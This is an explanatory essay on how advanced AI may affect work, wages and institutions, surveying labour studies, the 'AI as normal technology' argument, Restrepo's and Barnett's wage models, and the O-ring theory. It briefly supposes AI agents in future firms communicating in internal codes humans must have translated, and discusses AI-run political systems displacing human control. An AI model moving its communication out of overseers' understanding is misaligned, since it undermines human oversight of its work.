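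Most people changed their working lives surprisingly little. Winning a million kronor, nearly six times the median Swede's yearly disposable income, shortened the working week by only a little over an hour. The Swedish winners also didn't move to different employers or occupations.

Americans reacted more strongly. Golosov and colleagues estimate that a household earns about 50 cents less for every extra dollar of unearned income it uses in a given year. In the OpenResearch experiment, the drop was about 28 cents. If a household earning $60,000 began to receive $40,000 a year from the profits of AI, its earnings would fall to $40,000 at 50 cents per dollar, or to about $49,000 at 28 cents. Those would be big reductions in work, but far from a mass exit. The example also goes beyond the evidence, because the average US prize was worth only about $8,000 a year over the winner's remaining life.

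None of these studies shows what people do when they no longer need a job. The median winner in the US lottery study gained about $44,000 after tax, too little to retire on at 40. The OpenResearch payments had a known end date, which gave recipients a reason to keep their jobs, and the employment gap between them and the control group seems to have narrowed as that date approached.

A windfall also makes one person richer while everyone around them carries on as before. A lottery winner who quits at 45 has free afternoons but few friends who are free to share them. If everyone became richer at once, free time would be more enjoyable and working less would no longer mean falling behind the neighbours, so these studies may well understate how much people would cut back on work.

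Other American trials found no drop in employment. In the 30 randomised pilots reviewed in the American Enterprise Institute's *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), cash payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points on average. But only four of those pilots gave money to 500 people or more, and trials that rely only on surveys could miss part of the effect. Vivalt and colleagues found a fall in employment of 6.6 points in official records but 2.3 points in participants' survey answers, although the official records miss some freelance and gig work.

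People in the OpenResearch study spent most of their extra time on leisure, which counts against the expectation of a burst of new projects. They expressed more interest in starting a business, but there was no detectable increase in new businesses and no significant increase in degrees. They reported greater well-being than the control group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. Still, Miller, in *New Research*, mentions some evidence that cash recipients came to see work as more important, both for individuals and for society, so it seems that people can value work more while doing slightly less of it.

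### What work provides besides pay

Surveys that follow the same people for many years have repeatedly found that losing a job lowers life satisfaction by much more than the lost income explains. Collier's *After Work, We'll Have Each Other* illustrates some of the reasons with quotes from interviews that the anthropologist Claudia Strauss collected with people returning to work after the COVID-19 lockdowns. A Las Vegas bartender said he didn't want "free money for no work" and wanted to feel useful. A woman at a visitor centre in Michigan said she missed her job less for the money than for her sanity. They liked having company and a pleasant place to work, but most of all feeling competent and respected.

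People who are glad to be back at work may be more willing to talk about it than people who dreaded going back. But Collier reports that in broader surveys by the polling organisation Pew, about 85% of Americans typically say they are somewhat or completely satisfied with their jobs. She also describes a 2025 analysis of thousands of life stories that the US government collected from elderly Americans in the late 1930s. Work featured in them as prominently as family and community did.

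Retirement complicates this picture, since retired people don't have jobs either. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson cites research in which lower-income workers felt more purpose after they retired. People in more skilled and better-paid jobs tend to find more meaning in their work, so those who write about the importance of work probably find it more meaningful than most people do. Unemployment probably also hurts partly because other people look down on it, whereas people don't blame a 70-year-old for not having a job. If AI left most people without jobs, much of that stigma might disappear.

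People can also find purpose outside paid work. Stevenson shows that people in poor countries are more likely than people in rich ones to say their lives have an important purpose, largely because they are more religious. In Japanese government surveys, volunteering and community life were much more closely related to a sense of purpose than income was. For long periods, many women had no paid job and found meaning in relationships and their communities.

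Collier agrees that people can live meaningful lives without work, but she is less optimistic about what would replace it. In her view, people need the respect of their peers, and work lets them earn it through what they do instead of the family or group they belong to. She looks for evidence in groups that got their status from something other than work, including the courtiers of Louis XIV and working-class Italian Americans in 1950s Boston. They gossiped constantly, kept outsiders at a distance and, in Boston, bullied boys who did too well at school.

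Her most useful example is a 1984 study by the sociologist Susan Ostrander of rich women in a Midwestern city. Almost none had a job or had ever expected one. They spent much of their time raising funds for hospitals, orchestras and charities, and about a third disliked it but did it anyway. One said the "illusion of being useful" satisfied her. Keynes had worried about women like these in 1930, because he thought wealth had taken away their traditional tasks and left them with nothing better to do. But Ostrander's subjects found unpaid work that looked a lot like a job.

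These groups are small, and Collier chose them to make a point. But they suggest that people will still need respect when they no longer need money, and that a paycheck is only one way to get respect.

### Would rebuilding institutions keep people busy?

Cowen thinks AI will give people plenty of work and purpose over the next few decades, contrary to the worry that it will leave them idle. He told an audience at Google DeepMind in July 2026 that people will have to "rebuild all human institutions" around AI, including companies, charities and governments. He called this the most ambitious task humanity has ever undertaken. He expects people to find it exhausting, but said they will be "drenched in meaning". The United States took about 40 years to make good use of electricity. He expects AI to take less time, but much longer than the year or two that some people at Anthropic have in mind.

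Cowen also thinks AI gives people a strong incentive to work harder now. A dog trainer who learns to use it early gains a lead over other dog trainers, and an 18-year-old who waits until 23 starts five years behind. He says AI has made him much busier. This resembles Altman's prediction that people will be busier than they expect, but Cowen also expects total leisure to rise eventually. He thinks the extra leisure will come in a long stretch after years of intense work, as retirement does now.

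Some of the jobs he foresees are new. Many people might collect data that AI systems don't yet have, or take part in experiments on new drugs and devices. Americans might move to Peru or Kenya to help people there adopt AI in ways they find acceptable.

This is fairly weak evidence about how most people will spend their time. Cowen is a famous economist who is unusually keen on new AI models, and his listeners work at an AI company. One of his own examples also suggests the opposite. He had seen an advertisement from a think tank that, as he described it, wanted one person with AI agents to do the work of a whole think tank. If one person can rebuild an institution that used to employ forty, that person will work intensely while the other thirty-nine look for something else to do.

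If AI can do all mental work, it can also do most of the rebuilding. Cowen answers that people won't let it. He expects AI systems to become better than people at debating where political authority should lie, but he thinks people will insist on having that debate themselves. He also thinks Peruvians will want a human to listen to their concerns. That is plausible, but these arguments depend on people wanting other people involved, and being busy doesn't create that preference.

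### Who would pay?

Wanting to work only adds to the supply of labour. Suppose a machine can do an hour's worth of bookkeeping for $2. An employer who only cares about the books won't pay a person more than $2 for the same work. Bookkeepers who need $15 an hour to live will leave. Those who love bookkeeping and have another income may stay at $2, and the more of them there are, the less reason employers have to offer more. Some employers would turn down even a volunteer, because a volunteer still needs a desk and someone to check their work.

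So without demand for human labour, the desire to work leads to low wages or to unpaid activity.

One reply is that people who lose their jobs can still vote. They could demand that governments tax the owners of the machines and hire people as teaching assistants, park keepers or companions for the elderly, or that firms keep a minimum number of staff. These policies would give paid jobs to people who want to work, and could last as long as voters had real power. But voters also like being paid not to work. Cowen notes the popularity of Britain's "triple lock", which raises the state pension each year by the highest of inflation, wage growth and 2.5%. I expect many people would choose a cheque over a government job that paid the same amount.

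Government jobs might also fail to provide the respect that makes people want to work. In the 1970s the broadcaster Studs Terkel interviewed workers in Chicago, and Collier observes that the happiest felt skilled, respected and useful to their communities. It would be hard to feel useful in a job that everyone knows a machine could do better. But some of Ostrander's fundraisers doubted that their work achieved much, yet most of them enjoyed it.

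Managers may also keep staff because they like having them. A director with two hundred people reporting to her has more standing than one with two hundred software agents, and she may enjoy their company. In a firm with comfortable profits and inattentive owners, she could keep many of those jobs going for years, but the owners are paying for them and may eventually object. An owner who likes being surrounded by people can keep employing them for as long as the money lasts. Louis XIV's court, for example, put on feasts with hundreds of servants dressed as figures from classical myth. This kind of demand for people is real, but few workers would consider it a good future.

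The most hopeful reply is that ordinary people could pay one another. Imagine a town where everyone receives $1,000 a month from the profits of the machines and spends a fifth of their total income on their neighbours' services, such as music lessons, haircuts and home-cooked meals. Each person then earns an average of $250 a month from neighbours, which brings average income to $1,250. The other $1,000 they spend goes to machine-made goods. The labour share of income is 20%, the same as the share of spending that goes to neighbours, and nobody depends on a rich patron.

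If the townspeople decided that machines gave better music lessons, that share would fall, and so would the wages. The wish to work helps, because people who enjoy teaching will charge less, which makes their lessons easier to sell. But Collier expects people to get jobs like these through their relationships. A popular teacher with a large family might be fully booked, while a shy newcomer who wanted to work just as much would have the $1,000 and very few customers.

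## The case that institutions change slowly

Even if customers were happy to deal with machines and nobody cared about having a job, most people might still be working for decades because companies, courts and schools change slowly. Altman's remark about the economy's inertia is a loose version of this argument. The most developed version is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025.

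Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal technology", a term they also apply to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but by "normal" they mean that this will take decades and that people can stay in control of it. In the abstract of a May 2026 talk at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Narayanan called the automation of most cognitive labour a possibility "worth taking seriously".

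In September 2025, the newsletter AI as Normal Technology predicted that AI's effects would be gradual even if its abilities kept advancing rapidly. Neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should therefore change anyone's mind about this prediction. The sixteenfold rise in the share of freelance projects that AI can complete doesn't refute it either, but evidence that many companies had quickly reorganized around AI would.

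### From a new model to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, and individuals start using them. Finally, organisations, laws and social norms change so that the products can be used fully, a stage Narayanan calls adaptation. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use, covers the last two stages.

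Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for the World Bank, lists limits on speed at every stage. Applied to software, the scheme looks roughly like this:

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Cost of computing, researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | Coding agents | Unreliable results, knowledge that nobody has written down |
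| Early adoption | Programmers learning to work with agents | Time to learn, concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Software written for a single team | Company structure, laws, norms |

Products take longer to develop than methods, partly because practice in the real world is slow and risky. AlphaZero learned superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, and losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to improve them on real roads without killing anyone. Products therefore need users before they can get much better, but most users want to wait for a better product.

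Reliability is another obstacle. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk that Narayanan gave to machine-learning researchers in July, points out that an agent with 70% accuracy might complete the same 70 tasks out of 100 every time, so a company can hand over those 70 and keep the rest. Another agent with the same accuracy might have a 30% chance of failing at any task, so somebody has to check everything. The second agent would finish a job with ten such steps without a mistake only about 3% of the time. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years, and found that accuracy rose sharply but reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

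Early adoption also looks faster than it is. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. Those figures are now old, but the number of users is still a poor measure of how much work people do with AI.

Narayanan thinks adaptation is the slowest stage and takes decades. In July 2026 he said it had not really started, even in software, where people had adopted AI unusually early. He made an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself, and he and Kapoor have acknowledged that they are more likely to be wrong if one occurs. But he doubts that even self-improving AI would suddenly put everyone out of work, since a better model can't speed up a clinical trial or amend a regulation.

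These limits apply to organisations. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan note that someone who uses AI to attack a computer network doesn't have to reorganise a company first. AI could therefore cause serious harm quickly while changing most jobs slowly.

### Forty years to electrify the factory

The argument's main historical example is electricity. In *The Dynamo & the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David wanted to explain why computers seemed to be everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and he found that electricity had once caused the same puzzle.

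Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and power stations were running in New York and London a few years later. But according to the History News Network, even in 1900 there was little sign that electricity was making businesses more efficient. In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share didn't pass half until around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the decade that followed, about forty years after the first power stations opened.

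A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine. When electricity arrived, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and left everything else alone, which saved them very little.

The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work instead of around the engine, and spread them over a single floor. A worker could stop one machine without stopping the others. Workers gained more autonomy, so owners had to hire and train them differently, and it took years of experiments across many industries to learn what worked. Owners also had steam factories that still ran well, and David pointed out that it rarely paid to scrap them early.

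Narayanan compares the owners who only swapped the engine to companies that hope to use AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers. The comparison seems fair for companies with complicated procedures, but the forty-year delay is not a forecast for AI, because much of it came from buildings that lasted for decades, while an office can replace its software in a weekend. AI may also let some firms skip the reorganisation, as a later section discusses.

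### Deciding, checking and answering for the work

Narayanan and Kapoor expect jobs to change enormously once companies reorganise. Most work was manual before the Industrial Revolution, but many factory workers now program machines, monitor them and deal with breakdowns. They predict a similar change in mental work, with more and more of people's work consisting of specifying what AI should do, supervising it and answering for the results.

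They mean that people would audit AI systems, watch for unusual behaviour and design automatic shut-offs, rather than approve every decision. They think approving every decision would either turn the person into a rubber stamp or put the company at a disadvantage against less careful rivals. Narayanan compares this to ships. Nobody on a rowing boat had the separate job of steering, but a modern ship may have dozens of specialised roles for deciding where it goes and how it gets there.

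A modern ship carries far more cargo per sailor than a rowing boat, so the number of sailing jobs depends on how much more shipping people want. Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for software, at least, is far from its limit, since the amount produced has already grown a millionfold.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence also comes from software. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026) describes the work as a sandwich with three layers: deciding what to build, writing the code, and then testing, delivering and taking responsibility for the product. AI has mostly compressed the middle layer. In a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but releases by only 30%.

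Simple arithmetic gives a similar result. Narayanan estimates that coding was perhaps a third of the work. If a project needs 30 hours, 10 of them for coding, and an agent codes eight times as fast, the project would take 20 hours of other work plus an hour and a quarter of coding. The engineer could then finish about 41% more projects in the same time. Instant coding would raise that only to 50%.

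The GitHub result has two possible explanations, which matter for different versions of the overall claim. People may always have to do the deciding and checking, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe. Or software companies may resemble the factories of 1900 that attached new motors to their old belts. In that case, releases will catch up once the companies reorganise, and the human work in the outer layers may also shrink.

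Working out what users need and checking a product are both mental work, so AGI could do them at least as well as people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, that decision no longer gives any company an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. This reply works only if people contribute something to the harder decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they no longer do in chess, where a human paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. They think most jobs are different because speed matters less and people using AI will keep up with AI acting alone.

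Narayanan may not be entirely consistent about this. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses an interview in which he seemed to foresee AI "oracles" that chief executives could defer to on most big decisions. A chief executive who did best by deferring would be in the same position as the chess player.

The jobs that remain might also be unpleasant. In an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Princeton’s ‘AI Snake Oil’ author says the real fear isn’t thinking machines*, Narayanan worried that people could end up doing "janitorial work", cleaning up after AI systems that do most of the thinking. They might also become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had no real power to prevent. He thinks better design can avoid this.

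### What else holds employers back

Much of the knowledge in an organisation isn't written down, so an AI can't read it. An experienced engineer may know that one strange line of code is there because a big customer once complained. SWE-chat, a dataset of programmers' conversations with coding agents, suggests how much this matters. The programmers asked for help understanding existing code more often than for new code (19% of requests against 13%), and only 44% of the code the agents wrote remained in the programmers' saved versions. These were open-source developers who volunteered their logs, so they may not be typical. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a company that fires staff early loses the knowledge its remaining workers need to use AI well.

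Licensing reserves some jobs for people with the right qualifications, however good the alternatives are. Imas told Patel that a client who hires a lawyer is also paying for someone who takes responsibility for the work, and that licensing rules can keep people in a job for reasons unrelated to their ability. For example, Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars companies from offering therapy by AI, though licensed therapists may still use AI for administrative tasks.

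Fear of being sued slows the adoption of AI even where its use is legal. Most American doctors told the American Medical Association that they use AI, but this includes having it transcribe their dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor say that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation stop doctors from carelessly handing their decisions over to AI.

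Some laws go further and require a person to decide. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified health professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary. An insurer may use AI to help, but can't let it issue the refusal.

Public bodies can also restrict AI without passing a law. In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced limits on students' use of generative AI, as Education Week reported that month. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's moratorium covers all students. These rules don't reserve any job for a person, but children who can't use an AI tutor at school still need a teacher.

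Unions can write limits on automation into their contracts. In February 2025, dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts ratified a contract banning port equipment that works without any human involvement. The contract runs until September 2030.

In government, purchasing rules can matter more than how well a product works. Anthropic asked for assurances that the Pentagon wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026, according to The Next Web. The designation held back one supplier, but the Pentagon can still buy AI from others. Narayanan and Kapoor give the more worrying example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the drawbacks. Slow purchasing is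 probably only part of the reason.

Habit may be the easiest obstacle to remove, because a change in a product can make the choice for its users. Almost a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day. Use of these models rose sharply once GPT-5 began switching between models automatically.

### Which obstacles could last?

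One way to tell whether an obstacle gives a job lasting protection or only delays its automation is to imagine that a machine did the job flawlessly and everyone knew it. Habit and worries about reliability would fade. Unwritten knowledge would remain an obstacle a little longer, but an AI that sat in on a company's meetings for a year could learn much of it.

Liability might even start to favor machines over people. If machines made fewer mistakes than doctors, insurers would charge less to cover the machines, and a hospital could be sued for insisting on human diagnosis. Licensing that exists to guarantee competence could also stop protecting human workers, since a state could license the machine. A union contract lasts as long as the union can bargain for it, and a strike by dockworkers is a weak threat once a port can run without them.

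A right to a human judge could outlast all of these if people want one for reasons unrelated to how well machines decide, as with the moral objections described earlier. The same is true of rules requiring human jurors and elected legislators, and such rules could, at least in principle, last forever.

On Patel's podcast, Trammell said that human judges, jurors and legislators, and professional licensing, all strike him as "transitional". People have changed how they organise politics many times, from hunter-gatherer bands to empires, and what they expect humans to do has changed too. He predicts that AI-run political systems will tend to out-compete the alternatives once they are much more efficient.

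In the same conversation, Patel suggested that the difficulty of reorganising a company will eventually count against workers. Fitting AI into a workplace designed for people is hard today, and fitting people in may be just as hard once companies have designed their operations for AIs that think thousands of times faster. Trammell agreed, adding that a person who did a tenth of the job might slow down production or lower the quality of the whole product.

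The best reply is that societies can decide to keep people in charge. Narayanan and Kapoor write that even if the technical barriers disappear, "we don't have to cede control to AI", because shared norms, law and policy can keep humans accountable. Narayanan considers a world in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people "already dystopian", even if the AI behaves exactly as its designers intended. He admits that preventing it will be politically difficult and that success isn't guaranteed. Here he is urging people to preserve institutions that keep humans in charge, rather than predicting that institutions will change slowly.

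This reply has some historical support. Juries are slow and expensive, and elections regularly produce bad governments, yet many rich and powerful countries have kept both for generations. Efficiency was never the main reason for having them. But no country has had to compete with a rival whose government was vastly more capable because AI ran it, and a country losing a war to such a rival might quickly give up juries and elections. Trammell is also writing about the very long run, so he would count a rule that lasts another eighty years as transitional, even though it would outlast the career of everyone now working.

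Even permanent rules of this kind would protect few jobs. To keep most people employed, governments would also have to reserve ordinary work such as bookkeeping for people. Hardly anyone has a moral objection to machines doing that work, and customers would pay more every year the rule stayed in force. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that governments will do this. Their essay describes a world with much more advanced AI than today's, and they say they don't know what would come after it.

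## The case that work will shrink once machines can do it all

Pascual Restrepo, a Yale economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, examines how AGI would affect pay in *We Won’t be Missed* (2025), a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. He defines AGI as computers being able to do every kind of work, including physical work, which they would do by controlling machines. He concludes that people could keep working and even earn more on average than before, but that labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

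### Work that growth depends on

Restrepo treats output as the result of many kinds of work. The amount of each kind that gets done is

X = L + Q / α

where L is the hours people put in, Q is the computing power devoted to the work, and α is the computing power it takes to replace one hour of human work. With AGI, α is finite for every kind of work, though it may be so high that a person is cheaper. Restrepo also assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

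He calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing without ever more of it, or without its price rising out of control. His examples include producing energy, feeding people, logistics and science. He calls work supplementary if people value it but the economy can grow without more of it. His suggested examples are hospitality, crafts, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps his own field, academic economics.

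Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, or at least share it with people. If people kept food delivery to themselves while machines did everything else, the machines' output would keep doubling while deliveries stayed the same. Before long, the best use of an extra computer would be to deliver food. Supplementary work doesn't hold anything up, so people may keep some of it to themselves.

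### A ceiling on pay

If the computing power to do an hour of bookkeeping rents for $12 and bookkeepers earn $30 an hour, employers will switch to machines until bookkeepers accept $12. Pay doesn't have to fall to zero, because the computing power has other uses. If it could be used for $12 worth of drug design instead, a person who does an hour of bookkeeping frees it for that work.

Replacing a therapist might take five times as much computing power, at a cost of $60 an hour. If enough therapists will work for $35, nobody will use the machine. The therapists keep their jobs, but their pay can't rise above $60, however rich their clients become, because above that the machine is cheaper.

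Now let the number of machines grow while 100 people each work an hour at $12:

| Machine hours | Human hours | Value of output | Total wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | $2,400 | $1,200 | 50% |
| 900 | 100 | $12,000 | $1,200 | 10% |
| 9,900 | 100 | $120,000 | $1,200 | 1% |

Nobody's pay falls in the table, but labour's share of income collapses because all the growth comes from machines and the income from that growth goes to their owners.

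Better software would lower the wage ceiling for some workers. If bookkeeping came to need a tenth of the computing power and nothing else changed, the most a bookkeeper could earn would fall from $12 an hour to $1.20. But if all work came to need a tenth as much, prices would fall too, and $1.20 would buy what $12 used to. The real value of a person's wage ceiling therefore depends on how hard their work is for computers compared with other work.

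The ceiling could take a long time to matter. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second in 2023, and that one human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would therefore have at least 80,000 times the computers' capacity. The computers' total capacity would have to double 16 to 23 times to match that. This is a very rough guide, because AI may need far less computing power than a brain to do the same job.

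For most physical work, using a robot still costs much more than paying a person. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can do three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. But AGI could design cheaper robots and run the factories that build them, so the past rate is a poor guide to how prices would change after AGI arrives.

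Restrepo's model also assumes that enough computing power can make up for the lack of a human touch, which Imas would dispute. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a far better machine doctor. That is persuasive for medicine, but if a concert audience has paid to hear a human pianist, no amount of computing power can provide one.

Even so, the labour share could fall to zero if human concerts were supplementary. People would enjoy them but spend only a limited amount on them, and spend the rest of their growing incomes on other things. If people instead spent an ever larger share of their incomes on human performers, as in Trammell's example with the ceiling on machine-made goods, those performers would be a bottleneck that no machine could relieve. Restrepo classes hospitality and the arts as supplementary, but only as an illustration, without data on what people would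 buy.

### When the ceiling is too low to live on

If computing power costs $12 an hour, a bookkeeper who works at half the machine's speed can still earn $6 an hour through comparative advantage, because each hour of work saves half an hour of computing power. But if food and rent cost the equivalent of $8 an hour, the bookkeeper can't live on that wage.

In his Epoch article *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) makes this objection to people who cite comparative advantage as a reason not to worry. His definition of AGI also includes physical work.

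Restrepo argues that average pay won't fall below its pre-AGI level. If it did, a group of workers could set up a town without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn what they used to earn. Market incentives would already have drawn them there if it paid better, so the average worker must be earning at least that much. Some groups could still lose badly while others gained.

But the town would need land and energy. If a field could earn more as the site of a data centre than as a farm, the town might not be able to afford it. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, but replies that wages and income from land would still rise combined. That rise would benefit landowners but do little for their tenants.

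Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

A is the level of technology, L is labour including AI workers, K is other capital such as factories and railways, and W is land. The exponents add up to one. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output.

With made-up exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land, a tenfold increase in workers cuts the wage by 60% if nothing else grows. If factories and railways also grow tenfold and only land stays fixed, the wage falls by 21%. A thousandfold increase in both workers and capital would only halve the wage, and doubling productivity would make up the loss. So a shortage of land may lower wages slowly, while a shortage of factories could hurt workers soon after AI workers become plentiful.

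Barnett thinks better technology may well keep wages up for many years. He doesn't think it can do so forever, since even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years. In the past, wages couldn't stay below what people needed to survive, because workers starved and the shortage of labour pushed pay back up. With AI workers available, wages could fall as low as the cost of running a machine, which could be much less than a person needs to survive.

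He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100. The argument about physical limits gives little support to the 20-year estimate, since technology is very unlikely to run out of improvements by 2045. That estimate must depend mostly on a shortage of factories and other capital, which AI could help to build, so it looks rather high.

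### One weak step

In Restrepo's model, people and machines can work side by side without interfering with each other. In many jobs they would interfere, which economists describe with the O-ring theory. Collins (2013), in *Kremer’s O-ring theory of economic development*, explains that the name comes from the Challenger space shuttle, which exploded because one minor part, an O-ring, failed in the cold, although the other components were in order. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied the idea to production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can reduce the value of the whole product.

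At first, the need to get every step right protects people's jobs. Suppose a product is worth $1,000 only if all ten steps in making it go right, and people get each step right 99% of the time. All ten go right about 90% of the time. If the company gives one step to an AI that gets it right 90% of the time, the success rate drops to about 82%, and the company loses about $82 per product on average. Unless the AI saves more than that in wages, the company will keep the person.

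People also gain when AI takes over steps it can do well. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks that machines haven't taken. If machines take nine of ten tasks, someone who used to spend four hours a week on each can spend all forty on the tenth and do it much better. Because the quality of that task affects the value of all the others, the worker's income can rise. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure measures, which add up the tasks AI could do, will overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way.

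If the worker instead uses the time to serve ten times as many customers, the number of jobs again depends on demand. If customers want only twice as much, a company with ten such workers needs two.

The same multiplication can later exclude people. Suppose AI now gets each step right 99.9% of the time, while a person would get the last step right 95% of the time. The product succeeds about 94% of the time if the person does that step and 99% if AI does everything. Using the person costs the company about $49 per product in extra failures, so even a volunteer would be too expensive unless the computing power for that step cost more than $49. Comparative advantage doesn't save the person's job here, because their mistakes lower the value of the machines' work.

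Kremer found that companies do best by grouping people who make few mistakes. If AI makes the fewest mistakes, the same logic suggests grouping AIs with other AIs.

The problem is worse in the companies Patel imagines, which are designed for AIs that work much faster than people. If nine steps take an AI one second each and the tenth takes a person ten minutes, the person's step takes up over 98% of the total time. The AIs might also communicate in internal codes, which someone would have to translate for the person. Patel argues that these drawbacks could outweigh any advantage of hiring a human.

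Companies may already be grouping the steps they give to AI. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, found that AI is more likely to do a step if it also does the steps next to it. When the steps AI could do are scattered through a job, it does fewer of them. The researchers attribute this to the need for a person to hand work over and check it at every boundary between human and AI, so a company may give AI a step that a person does better in order to avoid two handovers. In their model, longer chains of AI steps bring gains only once AI quality crosses a threshold, so a job could look safe for years and then change quickly.

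Anton Korinek, another economist who studies advanced AI, expects something similar for wages. In the talk *The economics of transformative AI*, he argues that automation will probably raise wages up to some threshold and then cause them to collapse suddenly. He says that no economic law requires technology to create jobs, and that it did so in the past because people were the bottleneck. Rising wages are therefore hard to interpret, because they could occur both if people remain essential and in the years just before they stop being essential.

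This argument is strongest for work such as software, logistics and chip design, where the buyer only wants the result. It barely applies to a nurse whose patient wants her there, or to a judge whose ruling counts because a human made it. It also holds only if companies are free to remove the human step, which depends on the law and on pressure from competitors.

### Protection for people nobody needs

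Governments and employers have treated ordinary people well partly because they needed them to work. Once machines can do that work, people may be less able to use their votes to protect their jobs or get a share of the income from machines. *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine that Restrepo cites, develops this argument.

An industrial country needs skilled workers to stay rich and soldiers to stay safe. Its government therefore has selfish reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them, since workers can strike and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If machines can do all the work and fight the wars, a government loses little by neglecting its people. One that keeps spending on them may even fall behind a rival that spends the money on more machines.

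People still have a great deal of power today because they can refuse to work. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, points out that if people stopped working in any major sector, its output would fall to zero. Cotra's first milestone is reached when machines can keep a sector going without people, however badly. A general strike would still be devastating then, but a government could begin to imagine surviving one. Restrepo expects AGI to go much further, so that if half of all people stopped working, "we would not be missed".

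Rights would not necessarily disappear as soon as jobs did, since many officials believe in democracy and people could still vote. But on this argument, those rights would then depend on habit and goodwill, without the practical need that has helped to keep them in place. This weakens the earlier argument from slow institutions, because people would have less power to defend a law that reserved work for them.

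Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, agree that wages may collapse but expect most people to live very well. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate all work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They expect people to live on investments, rents and government payments, and argue that richer countries consistently spend more on people who don't work. In developed countries, public social spending has risen from under 10% of GDP in the early twentieth century to between 15% and 35% now.

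That record is encouraging, but it comes entirely from a period when governments needed workers. Those workers could vote and strike, and they expected to draw pensions themselves.

Their example of Qatar is a better test. Migrants make up about 94% of its workforce, while citizens receive most of the welfare benefits, including minimum pensions worth over $5,700 a month. The government hardly needs its citizens' labour but still looks after them, while the migrants whose work it does need get much less. So being needed for work is neither necessary nor sufficient for good treatment. But Qatar has few citizens to support, and they belong to the nation that controls the state. Equatorial Guinea also has a lot of oil for its small population, but most of its people are poor.

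Ownership might protect people better than government payments. Imas told Patel that he worries about people depending on a government cheque, because then "it really matters who's in power". He sees an advantage in giving everyone a share of the capital instead. But a government that no longer needed its people could take their shares too, so ownership only helps as long as courts enforce it. If the argument is right, people would do better to secure their ownership rights while employers and governments still need their work.

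### By 2030 or by 2040

People who expect machines to take over nearly all work disagree about when it will happen. On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. He expects them to speed up AI research so much that AI will match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away.

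The speed of progress in mathematics changed his mind. He thinks AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is best at, because researchers can test many ideas and measure which ones work. He also cites Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude led over 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel said that AIs are still worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve famous mathematical problems but can't be his video editor. But he expects automated AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to give AI much more general abilities in the process.

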